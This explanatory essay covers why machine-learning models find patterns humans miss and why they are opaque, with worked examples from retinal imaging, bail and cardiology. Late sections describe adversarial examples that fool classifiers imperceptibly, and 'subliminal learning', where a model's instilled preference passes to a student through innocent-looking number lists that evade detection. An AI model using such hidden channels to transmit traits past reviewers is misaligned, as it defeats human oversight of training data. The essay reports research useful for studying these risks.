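# Patterns that machine learning finds and people cannot, and why its outputs are hard to explain, predict and reconstruct

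## The question and the basic terms

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. People collect cases with known answers instead of writing out rules, and an automatic procedure adjusts a program until its output fits those answers. Some of the resulting programs do things that human experts cannot. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network to sort photographs of the back of the eye into men's and women's. The network is right far more often than chance, although retina specialists cannot readily do the task. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still described the cues behind such predictions as elusive. A cue is any piece of information in the input that bears on the outcome.

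Cases like this raise the questions of whether the program has found something real and why people who can read every number inside it still cannot say what it found. The second problem is usually called opacity. A system is opaque when its users or makers cannot follow how it produces its outputs.

### Weights, training and loss

A trained model is a mathematical function that takes numbers as inputs, such as the brightness values of each dot in a photograph. Its output is also a number, such as the probability that a photographed eye is a woman's. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how the function turns inputs into outputs. A neural network does this arithmetic in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the sum and passes the result to the next layer.

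Training sets the weights using examples with correct answers, called labels, and a loss, which is a formula whose value is larger the further the outputs are from the labels. For example, a model might have two weights, 0.5 and −1, and be trained on one example whose inputs are 2 and 1 and whose label is "yes". The weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. The standard formula for converting a sum *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), gives 0.5. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, which here is 0.69. Calculus shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and a small step in that direction takes the weights to 0.6 and −0.95. The sum is now 0.25, the probability of "yes" is 0.56, and the loss is 0.58. Training a real network repeats this step over a great many examples, changing millions or billions of weights at once.

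The training recipe is simple enough that students in a first machine-learning class often have to write the code for it themselves, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out. But it contains nothing about eyes or which cues to use. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, describe training as selection. The designer's choice of architecture fixes a space of possible weight settings, each of them a different model, and training picks one. Nobody writes the rule that the chosen setting carries out. Even with full access to the process, the designers can't always say how training arrived at that setting, which *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls "learning opacity". This is compatible with the recipe being simple, because each update takes only school calculus, while the combined effect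 of millions of updates can be hard to explain.

### Testing on new cases

A low loss on the training examples proves little about how a model will do on new cases. A table that stored every training example with its label would make no errors on those examples but would be useless on the next case. An out-of-sample test therefore checks the model on cases that played no part in training. Pizzochero and Ratti ran two such tests on a network that detects breast-cancer metastases in small image patches of lymph-node tissue. They trained it on slides from one Dutch hospital, holding back two of the ten. The network reached an AUC of 0.98 on the held-out slides and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

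AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two patches with cancer scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patches scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a cancerous patch with a healthy one. The model ranks three of these pairs correctly (0.9 above 0.6, 0.9 above 0.2, 0.4 above 0.2) and one wrongly (0.4 below 0.6), so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1.

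The AUC differs from accuracy, the share of right answers, which depends on the cut-off between "cancer" and "healthy". With a cut-off of 0.5 the same model gets two of the four patches right, and with 0.3 it gets three, while the AUC stays at 0.75. The retinal network of Korot and colleagues had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5% of the photographs correctly. Specialists also confuse the two measures. Yamashita and colleagues cite an earlier network's AUC of 0.97 and call it 97% accuracy in the next paragraph.

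In the lymph-node experiment, the second hospital is a more demanding test than the held-out slides. A good score on held-out slides rules out pure memorising, but those slides come from the same laboratory as the training slides. The network could therefore score well by relying on a quirk of that laboratory's preparation that happens to go along with cancer, and then do worse elsewhere. Pizzochero and Ratti measured how far each patch from the second hospital lay from its ten nearest training patches, using the network's internal coding and a scale from 0 to 1. The median distance was 0.11 for patches the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. The misclassified patches tended to be less like the training data, so even a good score at a second hospital is good evidence mainly about cases like those in the test.

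### What makes a pattern real

If a model passes such a test, it has presumably found a pattern. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) gives a criterion for when a pattern is real rather than merely apparent. He printed six rectangular frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. One program produced them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row and adding a different amount of random noise to each frame. Listing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A fairly clean frame can be described more briefly by stating the rule and then listing the dots that break it. Ten bits are enough to number any one of 900 positions, so a frame with ten wrong dots needs about a hundred bits plus one short sentence for the rule. In the noisiest frame, there are so many exceptions that this description is no shorter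 than listing every dot, so no pattern remains.

By Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in data if there is a description of the data shorter than a point-by-point list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Data with no shorter description are random.

A pattern that helps someone predict data also allows a shorter description of it. If noise flips one dot in four, a person who knows about the bars will still guess three dots in four correctly, and an ideal code can use that advantage to send the frame in about 730 bits instead of 900. Dennett illustrates the connection with two gamblers who bet on the next dot. Jones relies on the bars and expects a certain rate of error. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he calculates more and makes fewer errors. Both make money, and Dennett considers both patterns real. Experts' success with the pattern they know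 is therefore not evidence that the rest is noise.

Pizzochero and Ratti apply the criterion to machine learning and conclude that training is a search for real patterns, since the finished model is a compressed description of how inputs correspond to labels. Taken literally, this is doubtful, because the type of network in their own experiment has about eleven million weights, while the yes-or-no labels of its 32,000 training patches would fit into 32,000 bits. They compare the network with a list of both inputs and labels, which is far longer, but the network does not reproduce the inputs. The betting form of the criterion avoids this problem, because a network that predicts new cases better than chance has found some regularity, whatever its size.

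### Patterns that escape people

Dennett counts a pattern as real even if nobody can concoct the description, which leaves room for patterns that people miss. People can miss them for different reasons. Sometimes nobody has looked in the right place. Brown's regularity is an example, because Jones can bet on it too once Brown tells him about it.

Other patterns lie outside what human senses pick up. Dennett observes that rotating a symmetrical figure by a few degrees can hide its symmetry from viewers, and that rewriting the same 900 bits as hexadecimal digits would hide his bars. A creature with other sense organs might notice at once what people overlook. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016), the roboticist Hod Lipson similarly imagined an alien whose eyes have receptors for a fourth primary colour, and said it would have great trouble explaining to humans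 what it sees. Describing such a pattern in words is not enough to make people see it, but an instrument or a redrawn picture may be.

Other patterns have parts that people can see individually, but depend on too many of them at once for people to follow. Yamashita and colleagues measured 42 quantities in each retinal photograph, including vessel angles, colours and the shape of the optic disc, and a weighted combination of these distinguished men from women with 80.4% accuracy. A doctor can look at any one of these quantities, but nobody weighs all 42 at a glance. A deep network may combine far more, in units that no existing word describes. A computer can easily write out such a pattern in full, but reading it would not help a person understand it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, and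 his co-author Ramón Alvarado raised the possibility that some of the representations inside deep networks are permanently unknowable.

One case can involve all of these. Anyone could have measured the more oval shape of women's optic discs, but Korot and colleagues suspect that their network also responds to variations in brightness too slight for people to see.

### Explaining, forecasting, reconstructing

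People who complain that a model is opaque may want different things. An applicant whom a bank has refused wants an explanation of that one decision. An engineer about to release a system wants to predict its output in situations that have not come up yet. An investigator after an accident wants to reconstruct, step by step, the computation that led to a particular output.

Someone can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Dennett discusses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a single rule: a cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it can play chess. Anyone with enough patience can calculate each tick of the grid and keep a complete, accurate record, but that record won't include a reason for moving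 the bishop. An observer who realises that the cells are playing chess can give a reason (the bishop was under attack) and can often guess the next move from the position on the board without tracing any cells. The guess may be wrong, because the program may play badly. Even if the observer is right about why the bishop moved, they cannot predict the move ten turns later from that reason.

Neural networks are in much the same position as the grid. Every weight can be inspected, "billions as there may be", as *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) puts it, and a computer can log every multiplication. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) applies to deep networks. Runtime transparency means knowing what happened in one actual run on one machine. Algorithmic transparency means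 knowing the high-level rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs, and structural transparency means knowing how its parts carry those rules out. A log of a network's arithmetic helps with runtime transparency, but it doesn't show what the high-level rules are or how the weights carry them out.

### Sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), separated three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and states keep some systems secret, most people lack the technical training to read code, and some models work at a scale and in a manner that does not fit human reasoning, even for a trained reader who has the code. Disclosure can address the first source and education the second, but neither does much about the third. The third is the one that matters for the retinal network, whose makers had the photographs, the labels and the expertise and still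 could not name the cues.

An early case shows the difference. In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network to steer a Humvee by watching him drive. The network worked until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved. Pomerleau had programmed the network himself, so neither secrecy nor a lack of skill hid the fault from him. Scientific American reports that he still found it only by testing the network's responses to many different images. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to find the direction of the road, and the bridge had no grass.

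The standard philosophical definition of opacity predates the current wave of machine learning and comes from work on computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Opacity is thus relative to a person, so a system can be opaque to a patient and clear to an engineer. The definition also depends on what counts as an "epistemically relevant element", which Humphreys lets vary with the kind of process. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), these elements can include physical structures, mathematical states and reasons. *Grounds for trust* (2019) takes them to be the steps of a justification and divides the failure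 to know them into lack of access and inability to survey.

That last division matches Burrell's sources, since secrecy prevents people from accessing a system and scale prevents them from surveying it. Large networks are opaque in the second way, and plausibly in Humphreys's stronger sense, since no one could go through billions of weights and understand the part each one plays. How far this impossibility extends is less certain. *Solving the Black Box Problem* predicts that better analytic tools will reduce it, but allows that some systems may stay opaque whatever the tools. The definition is also demanding, because it requires knowledge of *all* the relevant elements. Pomerleau explained the swerve at the bridge without that knowledge, because he needed to know only about the grass.

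## Where human judgement falls short of statistical prediction

Simple formulas that anyone can read were predicting some outcomes better than experts decades before modern machine learning. Much of the early evidence comes from psychology. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of making a prediction from data about a person. In the clinical method, someone thinks the data over, perhaps with colleagues, and forms a judgement. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. Both methods can use the same data, including human impressions such as an interviewer's ratings, and they differ only in how they combine it.

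Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, for outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the formula did at least as well. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% (eight studies) to 16%. The gap remained even when the clinicians were more experienced.

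In many of the studies, formulas and experts were about equally accurate, so the common claim that formulas always beat experts is too strong. But formulas were rarely less accurate, and they are much cheaper to run than a panel of clinicians.

### The gain from consistency

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed that a formula built to imitate a person's judgements can predict more accurately than that person. Twenty-nine clinicians had read the personality-test scores of 861 psychiatric patients and judged whether each was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to reproduce that clinician's judgements, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then measured how well the clinicians and formulas matched the diagnoses, using correlation, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The clinicians averaged 0.28 and the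 formulas 0.31.

The formulas did better because they applied each clinician's own policy the same way every time. Suppose a clinician's policy has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, but tiredness and mood make the clinician stray from it, so that judgements and policy correlate at 0.8. If these deviations are unrelated to the outcome, the judgements correlate with the outcome at only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while a formula that always follows the policy correlates at 0.5. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan notes that the same judge treats cases differently from day to day, which behavioural scientists call noise. This argument for formulas fails if clinicians depart from their policy for good reasons, because the formula then discards useful information.

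In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes extended this work to what he called improper linear models, whose weights are not fitted to the outcome. In the simplest version, a person chooses the cues and the direction of each, puts them on a common scale and adds them with equal weights. On Goldberg's patients this gave a correlation of 0.34, better than the clinicians and the formulas imitating them, though weights fitted to the diagnoses reached 0.46. In predicting students' grades, human judges averaged 0.33 and equal weights reached 0.60. Weights fitted on one group of students and tested on others reached 0.57.

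Equal weights do so well because the exact weights often matter little. If one of two unrelated cues deserves twice the weight of the other, their equally weighted sum still has a correlation of 0.95 with the best possible weighted sum. If the cues correlate at 0.5, the figure rises to 0.98. Fitted weights also pick up accidents of the sample, which can reduce accuracy by more than the extra precision increases it. *Psychological AI* describes a modern relative of Dawes's method for predicting whether defendants will appear in court. This method selects a few cues, fits their weights and then rounds them, giving up precision to predict better.

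### How many variables people can combine

A linear formula adds up the effect of each cue separately. Many real relationships also contain interactions, in which the effect of one cue depends on the value of another. For example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones more strongly for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, which is a two-way interaction. If the size of that difference also depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way, and nobody can work it out by looking at the variables separately.

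Graeme Halford and his colleagues tested how far people can follow such interactions in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Their participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience reading this type of data. Each participant looked at bar charts of invented data on everyday topics and had to choose the wording that correctly described the interaction. Every variable had two values, so a three-way interaction took eight bars, as did a pair of two-way interactions. The researchers compared these two to keep the amount of reading constant, and likewise matched four-way interactions with pairs of three-way ones.

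Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. The researchers reported in UQ News (2005) that participants also lost confidence as the problems grew more complex. According to the same report, an overloaded worker may simplify a task by leaving parts of it out.

Halford and colleagues conclude that people can process about four interacting variables at most. They designed their problems so that participants couldn't split them into smaller steps. Experts at work can often split a problem up, write down intermediate results, or recognise a familiar combination as one unit. The limit also can't explain Meehl's results, because a formula that adds up cues has no interactions. It is more relevant to methods that search for interactions automatically.

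### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

One such method is the boosted decision tree, which adds up the outputs of many small trees of yes-or-no questions, each tree fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) used it to study bail in New York City. When judges there decide whether to release a defendant before trial, they are legally supposed to consider the risk that the defendant will not return to court. The study's data covered about 758,000 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013, and judges had released roughly three quarters of them. The model used a defendant's current charge, criminal record and age to predict failure to appear.

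Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest. Jailing the same number of people as the judges did would have cut crime, including failure to appear, by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Judges may care about more than failure to appear, but the researchers found that the gains extended to violent crime and were compatible with smaller racial disparities.

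These simulations rely on outcomes that could be observed only for defendants the judges released, a difficulty that *The Selective Labels Problem* describes. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. If judges jailed people who seemed agitated in the courtroom, the jailed defendants may have been riskier than released defendants with identical records, and a model trained on released defendants would underestimate their risk.

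Kleinberg and colleagues noticed that the problem runs in only one direction. If the model jails somebody whom a judge released, the outcome is on record. They also used the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, while some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 20 of them fail to appear, while a stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants and 16 fail to appear. The model now picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If seven of those ten are people who failed to appear, 13 failures remain among 80 released defendants, against 16 for the stricter judge. The calculation never needs the unknown behaviour of a jailed person. (The figures are invented, but in the real data this comparison also favoured the model.)

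The headline percentages need a stronger assumption, because the simulated policy also releases people whom the judges jailed. The researchers estimated outcomes for these people from released defendants with similar records, then checked how the results changed if the jailed defendants were riskier. The finding that judges misrank defendants is therefore better supported than the exact size of the gain. De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, add that the standard statistical corrections often fail here even when the records contain everything the judges saw, because if judges always jail a certain type of defendant, there are no released ones to learn from.

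### Broken legs and private information

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. A formula may predict with high confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, even though a broken leg is enough to keep him at home. How much experts gain from spotting such exceptions depends on how often they can tell real ones from imagined ones. Clinicians clearly beat formulas in only a few of the pooled studies, which suggests that they don't do this often enough to make up for their inconsistency.

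Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, measured both the value of doctors' private information and its limits. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital and trained a model on 16,405 characteristics of each patient, such as past diagnoses and laboratory results, to predict whether testing for a heart attack would find a blockage that doctors then treated. Testing meant a stress test or cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist inserts an instrument into the arteries of the heart.

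In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The researchers calculated that 62% of all tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, a common upper limit for good value.

The selective-labels problem also affects predictions for untested patients. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied 2,738 missed positive tests among high-risk untested patients, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found in the same held-out data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought this implausible, and electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, showed why. Doctors had seen these recordings, which held relevant information missing from the model's inputs. When the researchers added them for the patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all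 the highest-risk untested patients.

The researchers therefore looked at what happened to untested patients afterwards. In the group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% died or had a serious cardiac event within 30 days, although clinical guidelines call for considering a test when the risk reaches 2%. That group was only 0.15% of the untested patients, but the four riskiest groups, which together made up 6.9%, all exceeded the threshold. Doctors might have judged some of these patients too frail for treatment, but many had not even had an electrocardiogram, which doctors order on the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. The researchers also compared staff shifts, some of which happened to test more than others. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most had a death rate 2.5 percentage points lower over the following year, a reduction of 32%. For patients in general,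 the extra testing made no detectable difference.

Doctors seem to fall short of statistical prediction partly because they rely on too few cues. In the slides *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, Obermeyer reports that the best linear model of patients' true risk used 224 variables, while the best model of doctors' testing decisions used 49. Doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain. This fits the warning that overloaded people simplify. But the variable counts are only suggestive, because noisy decisions can also make a fitted model select fewer variables.

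Obermeyer points out that Dawes, Meehl and their colleague David Faust drew the opposite lesson in 1989: people use models that are too complex, and statistical models do better because they are simpler. The amount of data may explain much of the difference. Each extra variable adds more noise than information when there are only a few hundred cases, but a model built from hundreds of thousands of visits can use many weak cues.

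### When data are scarce

More variables do not guarantee an algorithm an advantage over people. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess defendants, takes in more than 130 variables. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes and repeats an experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people recruited online to read 50 short descriptions of defendants and predict who would reoffend within two years. In the original experiment, people were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. The repeat gave nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right, and judges seldom get such prompt feedback. But people and the model performed about equally well in the forecasting tasks of *Quantifying machine influence over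 human forecasters*.

People can also learn more from a small amount of data when they know how things relate. In *The value of conceptual knowledge*, Davies and Sankar (2026) analyse the case of a farmer who wants to learn the effects of two fertilisers from a single trial. A farmer who knows that both supply nitrogen expects them to have similar effects, whereas one who knows nothing about how they work has to treat the effects as unrelated. Expecting similar effects lets the farmer learn about both fertilisers at once by applying them together.

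In the model, each effect has the same initial uncertainty, measured as a variance σ². The two effects have a correlation of ρ, and random influences such as weather add a variance of σᵤ² to the trial's result. If the farmer knows about nitrogen, the best trial reduces the average variance of the effects by (1 + ρ)²σ⁴ / [2((1 + ρ)σ² + σᵤ²)]. A farmer who doesn't know about it sets ρ to zero and expects a reduction of σ⁴ / [2(σ² + σᵤ²)]. If σ² and σᵤ² are both 1 and ρ is 0.8, knowing about nitrogen lets one trial remove 58% of the uncertainty instead of 25%.

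As the number of trials grows, the value of the concept first rises and then falls. It disappears with unlimited trials, because the data then outweigh the farmer's initial beliefs. Davies and Sankar also cite a field experiment in Uganda, in which farmers who received both concepts and data made more profitable decisions than farmers who received data alone.

None of this is a defence of the clinicians in Meehl's comparison, because they fell short in combining evidence, which the farmer in the model does perfectly. The concept helps earlier, in deciding what to measure. Dawes's formulas also left that decision to people, who had to choose the cues and know whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

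## How training picks up patterns that people miss

A person chose the cues in Dawes's formulas. A network that learns from photographs starts with the brightness values of thousands of pixels, and training determines which combinations of them matter. These combinations can include patterns that no person would have chosen.

### Adding up weak cues

Suppose doctors measure something in patients and in healthy people, and the patients average slightly higher. The strength of this cue is *d*, the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within one group vary. For bell-shaped distributions, the AUC equals Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. If *d* is 0.1, the groups overlap almost completely and the AUC is 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

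If we add up *n* such cues that are independent of each other within each group, the gap between the two groups' average sums is *nd*. The random variation partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only by a factor of √*n*. The groups are therefore *nd*/√*n* = *d*√*n* standard deviations apart. With 400 cues of strength 0.1, the groups are 0.1 × 20 = 2 standard deviations apart and the AUC is 0.92, even though no single cue would be worth a doctor's attention.

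A doctor would also struggle to find any of these cues. With *m* people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/*m*) standard deviations. A gap of 0.1 standard deviations equals two standard errors when √(2/*m*) is 0.05, which requires 800 people in each group. With 100 patients and 100 healthy people, the gap is only 0.7 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance even with perfect notes.

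A formula can use such cues to improve its predictions before anyone can establish that a particular one is real. Suppose it gives each of the 400 cues a weight equal to the gap measured in those 200 people. About a quarter of the weights will have the wrong sign, but the formula still reaches an AUC of about 0.79 on new people, because the errors in the weights are unrelated to each other and partly cancel, while the real gaps add up. With 800 people per group, the AUC rises to about 0.90.

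Real cues are seldom independent, and adding up correlated cues doesn't cancel the noise they share. If every pair of cues has a correlation of *r* within the groups, the separation of the simple sum is *d*√(*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)). A correlation of 0.1 lowers the separation for the 400 cues from 2 to 0.31, and the AUC from 0.92 to 0.59. Adding thousands more cues would hardly help, because the separation can't exceed *d*/√*r*, which is 0.32 here.

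Correlation can also make a cue far more useful. For example, the brightness of two neighbouring dots in a photograph might correlate at 0.995 because the lighting affects both. The first dot's average brightness differs between the groups by 0.1 standard deviations, and the second's does not differ at all. A person looking at the photograph would mostly see the lighting, but subtracting the second dot's brightness from the first's removes nearly all of its effect. The gap between the groups stays the same, while the standard deviation of the result is only a tenth as large as that of either dot. The groups are therefore a full standard deviation apart, and the AUC is 0.76. The second dot is useless alone but helps here because it measures the noise in the first.

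### Interactions

Some cues predict an outcome only in combination. Suppose a stairway light has one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and is on when exactly one switch is up, a relation that logicians call exclusive-or. The positions of both switches together determine whether the light is on, but the position of one alone gives no information about it.

No weighted sum of the two switch positions can reproduce this. Such a sum counts up as 1 and down as 0, multiplies the positions by weights *a* and *b*, and adds a constant *c*, with a positive total meaning "on". The light is on when only one switch is up, so *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* must both be positive, and so must their sum, *a* + *b* + 2*c*. The light is off when neither or both are up, so *c* and *a* + *b* + *c* must both be negative or zero. But their sum is also *a* + *b* + 2*c*, which would then have to be negative or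 zero, a contradiction.

A hidden layer, a layer of units between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. For example, unit A can add the two inputs, while unit B adds them and subtracts 1. Both units then replace any negative result with zero, a common choice for a network's fixed rule. The output is A − 2B.

| Top switch | Bottom switch | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
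| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Unit B is active only when both switches are up, so it represents a combination that neither input contains on its own. The output is again a weighted sum, but of new quantities, which further layers can combine.

Someone looking for interactions among a hundred variables by hand would have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to check. Training can find a useful combination without checking each one, because the starting weights are random and some hidden units happen to respond to it slightly. Each step that lowers the loss then strengthens that response.

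Training is better at finding a combination of inputs when parts of the combination already predict the outcome a little. If an outcome depends on whether an odd number of twenty switches are up, knowing any nineteen of them doesn't help predict the outcome, and small changes to the weights have almost no effect on the loss. Training can easily miss such a pattern, as people can.

### Cues outside human perception

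An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In a photograph, the change can be too small for people to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these errors arise because models use cues that really do predict the label. Many researchers had regarded the errors as flaws in the models.

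A "feature" here is any number computed from an input. Let *f*(*x*) be such a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the label *y* be +1 or −1. The feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an adversary changes every input, within a fixed limit, to make *y* × *f*(*x*) as low as possible. Other useful features are non-robust. They predict the label in ordinary inputs, but tiny changes to the inputs can cancel or reverse this relationship.

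Changing one of the two neighbouring dots by a tenth of a standard deviation moves the difference between them by as much as the whole gap between the groups. Ilyas and colleagues show that vulnerability comes from the same source in a mathematical model with two bell-shaped groups. The best classifier is highly sensitive to directions in which natural inputs vary little, so a small change in such a direction has a large effect.

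Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random. If they picked "cat" for a photograph of a dog, they altered the photograph very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the altered photographs look normal but have the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% expected from guessing.

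The alterations might have slightly strengthened visible cues to the new label. Gabriel Goh investigated this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment gives stronger evidence against this explanation. Every photograph of a given class got the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labelled "cat". A network relying on visible signs of a dog would then misclassify ordinary dogs as cats. Yet the new network still classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs correctly. It must have learned cues that people don't see and that are also present in ordinary photographs.

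The reverse experiment removed such cues, using a network trained to resist adversarial changes. For each training photograph, the researchers adjusted an unrelated one until it produced nearly the same activity in this network's last hidden layer. The new pictures kept mainly the cues that the resistant network used. A network trained on them in the ordinary way classified normal photographs well and was much harder to fool. When the researchers made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but easy to fool. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture, so the pictures weren't just encoding the weights of the network used to make them.

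The hypothesis also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same fragile cues. Ilyas and colleagues tested five architectures, and those that learned most from the apparently mislabelled photographs were also fooled most often by another network's adversarial examples.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer to other networks and teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these exist alongside examples based on predictive patterns, and their argument depends only on the predictive kind. Goh also pointed out that their definition of a "useful non-robust feature" is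 too broad, because adding a visible cue to a meaningless but fragile quantity can produce something that fits it. Ilyas and colleagues reply that networks trained on such contrived features would not have done well on ordinary photographs.

People can see some of the cues in adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give each one. They did well above chance on most of the images. But choosing from a list of labels is easier than noticing a cue unprompted, and a correct guess doesn't show that someone could use the cue to classify an ordinary photograph.

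### Signals that pass between related models

Non-robust features are in the data, and separately trained networks can learn them. Other signals depend much more on the weights of the model that produced them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described one such case, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction that it loved a certain animal, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained something other than numbers and used the rest to train a student, which was a copy of the same original model without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's animal far more often than it had before training.

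*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen, a model whose weights are public, and also tested it with politicians. A Qwen student trained on ordinary numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while one trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Trump named him in about 78%. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma model and almost absent in Ministral, from the French company Mistral. For a few animals, training on numbers from a teacher that favored the animal made Qwen students less likely to name it.

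The numbers themselves show little sign of the teacher's bias. When van der Weijden and colleagues fitted a simple statistical classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones, its AUC was 0.53, the same as for one weak cue in the earlier calculation. A better classifier might separate them, but someone reading the lists would have no reason to suspect that an animal was involved.

### Why shared starting weights help

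Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) examines this version. Besides its outputs for the digits, the network has extra outputs with no assigned meaning. Training the teacher to recognise digits also changes its extra outputs, because both sets of outputs share the same inner layers. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and is trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on artificial inputs. It gains some ability to recognise digits, even though its training includes no digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher.

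A single training step shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same two weights, and the teacher's training changes them by +0.2 and +0.1. On some unrelated input, raising the first weight by one unit raises the output by 3, and raising the second by one unit lowers it by 1. The teacher's output on that input rises by 3 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. Training the student to match that output changes its first weight in proportion to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and its second in proportion to 0.5 × −1 = −0.5.

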